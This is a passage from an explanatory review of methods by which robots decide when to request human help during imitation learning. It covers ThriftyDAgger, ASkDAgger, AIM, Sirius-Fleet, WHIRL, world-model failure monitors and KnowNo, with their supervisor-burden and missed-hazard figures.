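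In the second test, a real da Vinci surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. It saw the scene only through low-resolution camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps of training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help, which it requested six times. HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 10 trials alone and in all 15 with help. A difference of two trials in 15 could easily be chance, and ThriftyDAgger was the only robot-gated method tested on this task. Behaviour cloning never succeeded, so the interventions taught the robot something that the demonstrations had not.

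### When fewer, longer interventions save effort

Whether a person prefers one long intervention to several short ones depends on how much each interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues write the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of context switches per episode, I is the average number of actions in an intervention, and L is the cost of a switch, there and back, measured in time steps. Multiplied out, the burden is C × L for the interruptions plus C × I for the steering, and C × I is simply the number of human actions per episode.

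In the successful training episodes of the peg task, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 switches and 43.6 human actions, SafeDAgger 3.89 and 19.8, and LazyDAgger 1.46 and 13.2. The burden therefore grows with the cost of a switch as follows:

| Method | Burden formula | L = 5 | L = 20 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88L + 43.6 | 48 | 61 | 96 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89L + 19.8 | 39 | 98 | 253 |
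| LazyDAgger | 1.46L + 13.2 | 21 | 42 | 101 |

ThriftyDAgger needs 23.8 more actions than SafeDAgger but 3.01 fewer switches, so it places less burden on the human only when a switch is more of a burden than about 8 time steps (23.8 / 3.01). Against LazyDAgger, the break-even point is about 52 time steps.

In the team's user study, which used the same task, a human action took roughly two seconds, so 8 steps take about 16 seconds and 52 steps take a little under two minutes. Someone already at the controls could switch faster than either, but someone who has to stop other work and walk across a building might take longer than both.

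The researchers excluded failed episodes from these averages because a failed episode runs until the time limit, which inflates its counts. But LazyDAgger failed in 30 of its 67 training episodes and ThriftyDAgger in only 10 of 86, so the exclusion affects the comparison. Over the full 10,000 steps, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests and the person performed 4,153 actions, compared with 82 requests and 996 actions for LazyDAgger. By these totals, LazyDAgger is less work for the person no matter how much effort each switch takes. ThriftyDAgger's break-even point with SafeDAgger, which made 334 requests, rises slightly to about 10 steps.

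ThriftyDAgger looks better per completed task, because its robot and supervisor finished 76 insertions during training, compared with 37 for LazyDAgger. Dividing each method's totals by its completed insertions gives break-even points of about 25 steps against LazyDAgger and 4 against SafeDAgger. These per-task figures suit a factory that counts finished products. For a laboratory with one afternoon of a supervisor's time, the totals are more suitable, weighed against the better policy that ThriftyDAgger produces.

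The formula also leaves out the effort of watching, which makes human gating look cheaper than it is.

### Ten people and three robots

Hoque and colleagues also included LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger in their user study of human and robot gating. The ten participants tried all four methods in random order. Under the robot-gated methods, a chime interrupted the card game when a robot needed help. If several robots requested help, they waited in a queue. Each session lasted 350 time steps, about ten minutes.

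| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Insertions completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

Here ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so its burden was lowest however much effort a switch takes. The robots completed 80% more insertions than under the next best methods, and participants found 58% more card pairs than with LazyDAgger. These gaps are large compared with the variation between participants, whose insertion counts had a standard deviation of about two.

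Participants rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about equally for mental load and frustration, and both better than SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. They filled in the questionnaire once, after all four sessions, so the ratings depend on how well they remembered each one. Some complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

With ThriftyDAgger, participants supervising three robots still spent 365 of 626 seconds steering, or 58% of the session, compared with 68% for LazyDAgger and 73% for SafeDAgger. At that rate, one person could not supervise six such robots, and larger fleets would need a rule for deciding which robot to help first.

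### A budget does not limit missed hazards

A budget roughly fixes how often the robot asks for help, but the number of dangerous states depends on the robot and its surroundings. For example, a robot might pass through 10,000 states and be allowed to ask for help in 100 of them. If 20 states are dangerous and have the highest scores, the robot asks for help in all 20 and makes 80 needless requests. If 300 are dangerous, it misses at least 200, however good the scores are.

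The peg experiment shows part of this. During training, the robot made 84 requests in 5,847 steps under its own control, a rate of 1.4%. In the 20 test trials with help, it made 27 requests in 1,696 steps, or 1.6%, even though its policy had improved. The policy succeeds 73% of the time alone, so without help it would have failed in about five of those trials.

A small budget per step can also produce a request in most episodes. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering a request, a 100-step episode would have a 63% chance of at least one. Real requests cluster, which lowers that figure, but Lee and colleagues still found high rates when they tested ThriftyDAgger's triggers on policies that succeeded about half the time. With thresholds at the 99th percentile, the stacking robot asked for help in 95% of failing episodes and 79% of successful ones. On the pushing task with one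 expert, the robot asked in 100% of failing episodes and 98% of successful ones, so a request gave almost no information about whether an episode would fail.

With two experts who pushed in different ways, the researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile, which should make a robot ask more often. The robot asked for help in only 58% of failing episodes and in 34% of successful ones. The experts' disagreement had probably raised the threshold, as it did for the plain ensemble. The chosen percentile is therefore a poor guide to how many failures the robot will catch.

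Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they kept the number of interventions the same for each method. Their own monitor uses a learned model to imagine 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and requests help if these look unfamiliar or resemble the moments just before people intervened in the past. After three rounds, robot and supervisor together succeeded as follows:

| Task | ThriftyDAgger | Liu and colleagues' monitor |
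|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Threading (simulated) | 77.5% | 98.7% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 70.0% | 82.9% |

So the same amount of interruption can leave very different numbers of failures. The researchers also compared the moments each method flagged with the moments people labelled as failures, dividing the overlap by the total covered by either. ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.04 and 0.20 on the four tasks, and the new monitor scored between 0.21 and 0.32, better but still far from agreement with people. The new monitor had one advantage in the comparison because a person watched it continuously throughout the first round.

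The risk score itself may be one reason for the poor timing. If the chance of success rises as the task progresses, a single risk threshold will tend to trigger requests for help early, when nothing is wrong yet, and miss problems near the end unless they are severe.

When Li and colleagues tried ThriftyDAgger with a large pretrained robot model on four real tasks, it still often interrupted runs that were going well. After two rounds of training, the robot's success rate without human help had risen from 35% to 50% on moving bread from a toaster to a bowl and by five percentage points on two other tasks, but had fallen from 65% to 55% on stacking blocks. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

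Li and colleagues also calculated a return on human effort by dividing the success rate with help by one plus the share of episodes in which the person intervenes. A robot that asked for help in every episode and always succeeded would score 0.5. ThriftyDAgger's final scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, so by this measure its choice of when to ask was little better than asking every time. Their own trigger, which detects stalled progress, scored between 0.59 and 0.77.

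### Setting a target for missed hazards instead (ASkDAgger)

An engineer who cares about missed hazards would rather specify an acceptable rate of them directly. In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) criticise ThriftyDAgger for asking at a fixed rate regardless of how well the robot performs. Their method adjusts the threshold to track a target that the user chooses. The target can be sensitivity (recall), the share of would-be failures in which the robot asks; specificity, the share of would-be successes in which it does not ask; or a minimum success rate for robot and teacher together.

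Following such a target requires knowing which requests were necessary, and an ordinary handover doesn't reveal this. With ASkDAgger, the robot shows its plan when it asks for help, for example by marking on a camera image where it would pick up an object and where it would put it. The teacher either approves the plan or rejects it and demonstrates a better one. Each answer shows whether the robot would have succeeded at that level of uncertainty.

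The computer then sets the threshold in four steps:

1. It takes a window of recent decisions and corrects the older uncertainty scores for the general decline in uncertainty as the robot learns.
2. It fits a curve that gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty, using the plans the teacher has judged.
3. For decisions the robot made without asking, it fills in the missing outcomes by drawing "failure" or "success" at random with the probability given by the curve.
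4. It finds the threshold that would have met the target, repeats the random draws several times, and takes the median of the resulting thresholds.

The robot also asks at random in a fixed share p of cases, so that the teacher judges some confident plans too. These requests catch some failures that the threshold misses. If the threshold alone catches a share σ of failures, the two together catch σ + p(1 − σ). With a target of 90% and p = 20%, the threshold has to catch only 87.5%.

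Luijkx and colleagues first tested this on a program that learned to read handwritten digits. They tried nine sensitivity targets from 0.1 to 0.9, and the measured sensitivity was within 0.01 of each. At a target of 0.9, it was 0.899 with step 3 but only 0.628 without it, because nearly all the judged cases then came from the uncertain end, which made the threshold too high.

The program met its target but still made many unnecessary requests. With a target of 0.9, the published figures imply that it asked for help with roughly 45% of the digits it would have read correctly. With a target of 0.5, it asked for help with 19% of them.

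The method also kept sensitivity near 0.9 on four simulated tasks in which an arm sorted and packed objects in response to commands such as "put the red blocks in the bowl". After 300 demonstrations, its policies did at least as well as those trained with SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and the teacher demonstrated far fewer actions because approved plans also served as training examples. Much of the advantage came from relabelling. If the robot planned to pick up the wrong object, the teacher could name a command that the plan would have fulfilled. Relabelling raised performance on unfamiliar objects by 62% on average.

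The comparison is weaker evidence about ThriftyDAgger than it seems. The version in these experiments took its risk score from the policy's own output instead of training a separate Q-function. The teacher was a program that checked each plan by running it in the simulator.

A real arm then learned to insert coloured bolts into a model engine, with a person answering its questions. Sensitivity again stayed near the target. Approving a plan took the person 3.7 seconds on average, and demonstrating a new one took 7.0 seconds. The arm needed about 25 seconds to carry out an action, so the whole cycle shrank only from 40 seconds to 37. These timings come from a 45-minute video of one session, and Luijkx and colleagues have not yet studied how tiring the questions are for other people.

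ASkDAgger works only where the robot can state its plan and wait for an answer, which suits picking and placing but not continuous steering. It also needs failures to learn from. In the robot experiments, the window had to contain at least 15 plans the teacher had rejected. A robot that fails once in 500 decisions would need at least 7,500 decisions to produce 15 rejected plans, and by then the oldest would come from a policy the robot no longer uses.

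## Learning from past takeovers when to call (AIM and Sirius-Fleet)

Each recording of an expert taking over from a robot shows a situation in which the expert thought help was needed. A robot can learn from these recordings to predict the next takeover and request it. AIM does this by learning where the robot's action would differ from the expert's. Sirius-Fleet and its predecessor use a learned world model to predict what the robot will observe next, then check whether the prediction resembles the moments before past takeovers.

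### A swerving car and an easy curve

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, by Cai, Peng and Zhou, proposes the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM). It starts from two moments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates random roads with traffic. In the first, the car ahead suddenly turns right. The expert sees a need to take over, but the variance among the copies of the policy stays low, so a robot using EnsembleDAgger's doubt rule would not request help. In the second, the robot approaches a curve that it has learned to handle. The expert sees no need to take over, but the variance rises above the threshold and triggers a request.

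Variance measures only how much the copies disagree, so it can be low when they share a mistake and high when their steering differs harmlessly. These two moments show that such errors occur but not how often, because Cai and colleagues picked them as illustrations.

### Learning where the robot and the expert differ

AIM trains a network called a proxy Q-function to score each combination of situation and action. A high score means that the expert would probably take over, whereas a high value from ThriftyDAgger's Q-function means a high estimated chance of success.

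The network trains on situations in which the expert acted. In each one, it learns a score of −1 for the expert's action. Training then compares that action with the one the robot's current policy would take. If the squared difference between them exceeds a tolerance ε, the network learns a score of +1 for the robot's action. Otherwise, the robot's action gets no target of its own, and its score tends to fall towards the −1 of the nearby expert action.

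For example, suppose the expert steers at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, the robot would steer at 0.1, and ε is 0.04. The squared difference is 0.25, which is above ε, so the robot's action gets a target of +1. If the robot would steer at 0.55 after more training, the squared difference falls to 0.0025, which is below ε, and the action no longer gets that target. Ensemble disagreement doesn't compare the robot's action with the expert's.

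These targets cover only situations in which the expert has acted. To reach the others, AIM adds temporal-difference learning, which, as in ThriftyDAgger, moves each estimate towards the estimate for the following step. Its loss is

loss = (Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over all the actions a′ the robot could take there, and γ is 0.99. If the score is 1 at the moment of an expected takeover, this pulls the score one step earlier towards 0.99 and the score 50 steps earlier towards about 0.6. The robot can therefore request help before it makes the mistake. The estimate is also pessimistic, since it assumes that the robot's next action will be the one most likely to provoke a takeover.

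Looking ahead in this way made AIM's policies much more successful. In MetaDrive, they reached a success rate of 0.82 with the temporal-difference loss and 0.57 without it, which is about the same as ThriftyDAgger's 0.58 in the same study.

The complete procedure has four stages:

1. The expert watches the first one or two runs and takes over when necessary, which provides the first training examples.
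2. The computer scores the situations the robot has been in, using the actions its current policy would take. It sets the request threshold so that a share δ of the scores lies above it. Cai and colleagues chose δ = 5% to balance safety in training against the expert's effort.
3. The robot requests help when its score exceeds the threshold.
4. The expert keeps control until the squared difference between the two actions is no larger than ε, which is set to the average squared difference over the expert's data.

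### AIM's results in driving and in a grid world

Cai and colleagues compared the methods at a fixed budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement. They trained each method five times in MetaDrive and tested the policies without the expert on roads not used in training. They also used MiniGrid, in which a robot that sees only the squares around it moves through four rooms, opening doors on the way to a goal. PVP, one of the human-gated methods in the comparison, also learns a value function from the expert's takeovers.

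| Method | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive expert steps / all steps | MiniGrid success | MiniGrid expert steps / all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 0.84 | – | 0.78 | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 0.61 | 900 / 2,000 | 0.20 | 200 / 2,000 |
| PVP (human-gated) | 0.62 | 400 / 2,000 | 0.34 | 200 / 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 2,000 / 3,600 | 0.38 | 2,000 / 5,600 |
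| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.42 | 2,000 / 7,400 |
| AIM | 0.82 | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.63 | 400 / 4,400 |

AIM's lead is large compared with the variation between training runs. In the MetaDrive simulator, the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 to 0.09 for the three robot-gated methods, and AIM nearly matched its teacher, which failed on about one road in six.

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In the final MetaDrive results, the two methods used almost the same number of expert steps, but AIM learned a better policy from them. In MiniGrid, AIM used a fifth as many expert steps as ThriftyDAgger and had a higher success rate.

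The comparison with human gating depends on how one counts effort. Under HG-DAgger and PVP, the expert watches throughout, so every step counts toward the budget, even when the robot is driving. These methods therefore stopped after 2,000 steps, while AIM continued for 7,700. If watching is less tiring than steering, this way of counting overstates the expert's effort under human gating.

To see whether AIM requests help at dangerous moments, the researchers examined safety-critical situations, which they define as those where the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply. They measured the deviation ratio, the share of these situations in which the robot's action differed from the expert's by more than the tolerance. AIM's ratio stayed well below EnsembleDAgger's and ThriftyDAgger's throughout training, and after 5,000 steps it was almost the same as PVP's.

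A situation counts as safety-critical if the vector of the expert's steering and acceleration has a length above 0.5, so even hard acceleration on an empty road would qualify. The ratio measures how well the policy has learned, not whether the robot requested help when it was about to make a mistake. A policy could have a low ratio and still make no request in the few cases where it deviates. The study therefore does not give a rate of missed hazards for AIM.

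A separate experiment gives better evidence that AIM asks at useful moments. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch on only the demonstrations AIM had requested, leaving out those from the first watched runs. At each dataset size, it succeeded about as often as a policy trained on demonstrations collected by PVP. This suggests that the demonstrations AIM requested were about as informative as those an expert chose to give while watching continuously.

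### The expert was a neural network

The "human" expert in these experiments was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning over 20 million steps. The study has no human participants, and Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always behaves correctly.

This matters more for AIM than for most methods, because AIM is supposed to learn when a person would take over. In the initial runs, the simulated expert takes over exactly when its action differs from the robot's by more than ε. AIM then uses the same rule to decide which of the robot's actions get a score of +1. The experiments therefore show that AIM can learn a takeover rule already built into its training. People may depart from that rule by tolerating a large difference on an empty road, taking over early because they are nervous, or missing a danger because they were looking elsewhere.

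The network also responds instantly, but a driver busy with something else might take the wheel too late if the request came just as the car ahead swerved. Cai and colleagues count steps of expert control but not context switches, so their figures do not show how often AIM would interrupt a person.

### Can the requests fade away?

Cai and colleagues say that AIM requests help less often as the robot improves, because its scores fall towards −1. But the threshold is a quantile of those scores, as in ThriftyDAgger, so it falls too. A robot that kept meeting the same mix of situations would still request help at about 5% of the steps it controls, however good it had become.

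The amount of help can still shrink for two reasons. First, the record includes difficult situations from early in training. If a better policy no longer gets into them, fewer than 5% of its new situations exceed the threshold. Second, interventions can get shorter because a better policy agrees with the expert sooner. Suppose a robot makes 5 requests in 100 steps of its own control. If each intervention lasts six steps, the expert acts on 30 of 130 steps, or 23%. If each lasts two steps, the expert acts on 10 of 110, or 9%, although the robot interrupts just as often.

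On a simple test road without other traffic, AIM eventually stopped requesting help. The only obstacles were traffic cones and a roadblock, so the robot could learn to handle all of them. After 2,000 training steps, AIM requested help only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 steps, it no longer did so at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it made no requests, while ThriftyDAgger still requested help near the cones.

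On MetaDrive's varied roads, the expert controlled 24% of AIM's steps over the whole of training, compared with 21% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for EnsembleDAgger. During the first 4,000 steps, AIM had used less help than either. If AIM's rate fell over time, as its design intends, ThriftyDAgger's must have fallen too, since its average ended up lower. AIM's advantage in MetaDrive is therefore that it chooses better moments for help. The evidence that AIM needs less frequent help comes from MiniGrid, where the expert controlled 9% of the steps.

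### Imagining the next few steps

AIM judges the robot's present situation and action, and relies on temporal-difference learning to have absorbed what usually follows. A world model lets the computer work out several possible continuations and judge those. This is how the monitor of Liu and colleagues works, which prevented more failures than ThriftyDAgger with the same number of interventions. At each step, the monitor does the following:

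1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's own position readings into a short list of numbers, the latent state.
2. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the two alternate for ten steps. The world model includes a random element, so 200 repetitions give 200 different futures.
3. The monitor measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest state in the human demonstrations. If the average distance exceeds 0.06, the robot requests help because it is heading into unfamiliar territory.
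4. Otherwise, a classifier estimates how likely each future is to end in failure. If the average exceeds 0.6, the monitor marks the current state as risky. The robot requests help when five of the last ten states are risky.

The rule in step 4 filters out brief false alarms, but it also uses up some of the warning time. If the monitor first detects a failure ten steps ahead, the fifth risky state comes four steps later and leaves a person about six steps to respond. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, six steps take about 0.3 seconds. Liu and colleagues tested only slow tasks, such as fitting a nut or packing a coffee pod, in which an operator can usually undo a mistake, and they name faster settings as future work.

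Liu and colleagues learn from human takeovers, whereas ThriftyDAgger collects the robot's failures. They label the states just before each takeover as failures, reasoning that the person had seen something going wrong. They give the classifier a third category for states in which the person is in control, because these often resemble the states just before a takeover. Separating the two made the classifier more accurate.

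The distance check responds to unfamiliar scenes, and the classifier responds to small differences at a delicate step, such as threading. On both simulated tasks, the complete monitor gave a higher success rate than either check alone. A third kind of monitor, which measures how well a network can reproduce the camera image, missed many failures because an object that just misses a hole changes only a few pixels.

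When this monitor requests help, the person watches and then decides whether to take over. If they don't take over, the request may have been unnecessary, which an automatic handover would not reveal.

In the first round of deployment, a person watches all the time, so every takeover they consider necessary enters the training data. But in later rounds, the person watches only when the robot requests it. If the monitor misses a hazard, nobody takes over, and the classifier gets no example of what it missed. Occasional random checks, as in Luijkx and colleagues' ASkDAgger, would provide some of these examples.

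The monitor's timing also differs considerably from people's. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from each human takeover to the nearest predicted failure, and from each predicted failure to the nearest takeover, and averaged the two. This average was 24 to 89 steps across the four tasks, compared with 32 to 95 for ThriftyDAgger. On nut assembly the two methods were almost equal. Each task had only one human operator, so the classifier may have learned that person's idea of danger.

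### From one task to many (Sirius-Fleet)

Sirius-Fleet, from the same laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, applies this approach to a group of robots that share one policy for many tasks. Most earlier monitors were each built for one task, which becomes impractical as tasks are added because each new task needs its own model of what failure looks like.

Sirius-Fleet trains one visual world model on large and varied robot data and uses it for all tasks. During deployment, the world model predicts the latent states that the robot's next actions would lead to. Two anomaly predictors check these states, one for signs of failure and the other for unfamiliarity. If either detects a problem, the system calls a person, whose corrections are added to the policy's training data.

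The predictors' thresholds change as the robots become more capable, so that the robots call for help less often. A fixed threshold that suited an early policy would keep triggering requests in situations the policy has since learned to handle, as on AIM's curve. But if the system relaxed a threshold because people had been taking over less often, the drop could reflect missed hazards rather than progress, since people rarely take over when nobody has called them. Adjusting the thresholds therefore takes some evidence from outside the requests, such as the number of tasks that failed without a request.

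Takeover labels also require somebody to have watched the robots. Two other monitors use different training signals. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a world model that learns only what normal work looks like, and uses its uncertainty as the failure score. The test data include recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. *Foresight* (2026) needs only a success or failure label for each complete run, and learns from a world model's predictions which moments point to failure. It does not need access to the policy's internal states, so it could monitor someone else's policy. But large world models are slow, which makes them hard to run on the robot itself or use for fast movements.

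### Predicting takeovers to avoid them

A world model can also predict the takeover itself. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present WHIRL, which trains a robot arm with a four-fingered hand by reinforcement learning. A person watches, presses a foot pedal to take control, and steers the hand with a sensor glove. The pedal's state labels every step, and the world model learns from these labels to predict the probability that the person will be in control at the next step. It also predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the run will end.

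WHIRL does not send requests. The person decides when to take over, so training is human-gated throughout. The predictions instead change what the robot learns, by adding this score to its training objective:

score = reward − 1.0 × (chance that the run ends) − 0.4 × (chance of a takeover) − 1.0 × (ensemble disagreement)

The robot therefore learns to avoid situations in which the person would probably step in. The disagreement comes from five copies of the part of the model that predicts the next latent state. This disagreement also controls how much the robot learns from the model. At a disagreement of 0.03, the model's contribution has half its normal weight, and at 0.05 it has about an eighth.

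Yin and colleagues compared WHIRL with a version that has no world model. They tested both without human help:

| Task | Without the world model | With the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Picking up a LEGO piece | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Picking up an object and placing it | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pulling a drawer open | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Opening a drawer, placing an object, closing it | 12/20 | 17/20 |

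The differences on the two drawer tasks could still be chance. WHIRL also needed less human control during training. On the drawer-pulling task, the person controlled the robot for 1.8% of the steps in the last five episodes, compared with 11.3% without the world model. When the researchers switched off only the takeover penalty on two of the tasks, the robot depended on the person for longer. They don't report success rates for that version, so it isn't clear how much of the gain in the table comes from predicting takeovers.

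Each figure comes from one training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. To limit bias, the operator followed a fixed rule and took over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. The model learned from takeovers made under this rule, and Yin and colleagues warn that it might need recalibration for a more cautious or more relaxed operator. They also kept the takeover prediction out of the reward because it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger.

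The takeover prediction covers only one step ahead. The arm acts 20 times a second, so using the prediction as a trigger would give a person a twentieth of a second's notice. A longer forecast would give more time, but the researchers found that errors built up when the model predicted several steps in a row.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

A monitor that judges predicted futures, unlike one that judges the present, can fail because the world model wrongly predicts that the robot will recover. The predicted future then looks safe, and the robot does not request help. Two studies from 2026 show that an ensemble of predictors does not always disagree in such cases, so the error can go undetected.

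Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, examined the type of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of reinforcement-learning systems. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, and added an ensemble of five predictors. Disagreement among the predictors was a good sign of unfamiliarity for a single step, but it could mislead over a sequence of 50 predicted steps. Sequences that began in an unfamiliar state tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the predictors agreed again even though the prediction had moved further from what would really have happened. If the familiar states were also successful ones, the predictions became too optimistic.

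This is the worst kind of error for a help request. A robot arm might have knocked a cup into a position the robot has never encountered, while the model predicts a sequence that ends with the cup safely in the gripper. In models that predict body positions directly, without first compressing images, predictions typically become unstable instead as errors accumulate, and disagreement rises. Berger and colleagues regard their account of the drift as an observation, not yet a firm finding. Liu and colleagues' monitor uses another type of world model and looks only ten steps ahead, so it may be less affected, but nobody has tested it for this effect.

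The disagreement can also be low from the first step. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery area that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The model had never encountered the slippery area, so its predictions there were wrong. But the ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside the area as outside, and remained below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The camera image looked normal and all the predictors had learned the car's original speed, so they agreed on the wrong position.

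Cao and Bansal's remedy is to compare the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image. In the slippery area, this prediction error rose sharply at once. The system allows for a wider range of possible states when recent errors are larger, and it judges safety by the worst of them. If the worst case looks dangerous, a separate safety policy takes over. The system does not ask a person for help, but the same signal could trigger a request.

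They also tested this on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, including failed ones, and counted how many failures each method prevented. When the model received camera images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the next best method prevented half as many failures as the best one. Ensemble disagreement did respond when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, a movement unlike anything in the training data. This method therefore detects some unfamiliar events but misses others, particularly those that look ordinary on camera.

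The prediction error has the opposite weakness, because it appears only after events have differed from the prediction. That was early enough for the slippery car, which was still some distance from the obstacle, but it would not help with a glass that slips from the gripper without warning. The extra caution also left more runs unfinished when the researchers disturbed the model's timing in a simulated task, because the policy often could not continue after the safety policy had pulled the arm back. A method based on ensemble disagreement had even fewer failures in that test, but it often stalled.

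Larger world models do not remove the problem. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot, and compared how the policies failed. For example, a policy might drop a cloth in reality but reach for the wrong object in the world model. On the simulated two-armed tasks, the world models' rates of planning and execution failures differed from the simulator's by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

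They also looked for small changes to a scene, such as a basket in a slightly different place, that made a policy much less successful. In 95.2% of these comparisons on the two-armed tasks, the world model understated the drop in success. A monitor with the same fault would tend to miss hazards when a small change has made a familiar task difficult. However, the benchmark runs whole tasks inside the model. A monitor restarts from a new camera image every few steps, so its errors have less time to grow.

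### How good an alarm has to be

Few of these studies report missed hazards directly. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports them for a monitor that starts a preset recovery when it detects a failure. In 40 trials in which a real robot packed reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures with no false alarms, and the robot recovered from 13 of the 15. In simulation, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures and the robot recovered from all 11. With only 18 real failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. A person on call could perhaps have dealt with the two failed recoveries, but the monitor would not have alerted them to the three failures it missed.

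Detecting a failure is also useless if it is too late to act. *RESCUE* (2026) branches off from a robot's run at different moments and tries an intervention at each one to find how late that intervention can still save the task. This depends on the intervention and on how much time is left. A person who can reposition a cup may be able to help later than a program that can only restart the task.

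In the same framework, if the only response to an alarm is to stop the robot and start again, even a detector that catches every failure immediately is worth using only if its false-alarm rate stays below about 3%. Above that rate, the restarts do more harm than the alarms prevent. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the diffusion loss interrupted between 8% and 48% of successful episodes on the stacking and pushing tasks. A false alarm is much less disruptive than a restart if somebody is free to look at the camera image and let the robot continue.

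## A language planner that asks when several options remain (KnowNo)

An ambiguous instruction can leave a robot unsure what to do before it moves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo for robots that use a large language model to turn instructions into plans. The robot lists possible next steps, drops the unlikely ones, and asks a person if more than one remains. The user chooses in advance what share of tasks the robot should plan correctly with a person's help, and conformal prediction sets the cut-off for unlikely steps to meet that target.

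### From an instruction to a question

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The user means the plastic one, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles the instruction in five steps:

1. The language model receives a list of the objects in view, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps.
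2. The computer adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E.
3. The language model has to name the correct option with a single letter. The computer reads off the probability the model gives to each letter and treats it as the model's confidence in that option.
4. The computer keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
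5. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Option | Confidence | At least 0.30? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.09 | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | no |
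| Pick up the metal bowl | 0.03 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl", the first option might have scored 0.93, and the robot would have acted without asking.

The multiple-choice format avoids a bias against long sentences by scoring only the letter of each option. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long sentence scores lower than a short one with the same meaning. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated tabletop task with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks". The robot asked for help in every trial when it scored sentences and in 79% of trials when it scored letters.

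### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of scenarios for which somebody has already marked the right option. For each one, the computer calculates

score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option)

A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence. Suppose nine calibration scenarios have scores of 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.38, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88, and the user accepts an error level of 20%. KnowNo takes the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

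Setting the threshold at the eighth smallest calibration score gives the right option an 80% chance of entering the set, provided the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are put in order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. If it is, it is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score, and the right option passes the threshold.

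In general, with N calibration scenarios and an error level of ε, the computer takes the score in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

and the right option is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios. At an error level of 15%, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so k is the 341st smallest score.

This argument holds even if the language model is poor or its confidence is inaccurate. A poor model often gives the right option low confidence, which lowers the threshold, so more options enter the set and the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

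The threshold also minimizes the average size of the set, provided the model's confidence is accurate. This does not necessarily minimize how often the robot asks for help, because it interrupts the person once whether the set has two options or five.

### One calibration set for many tasks

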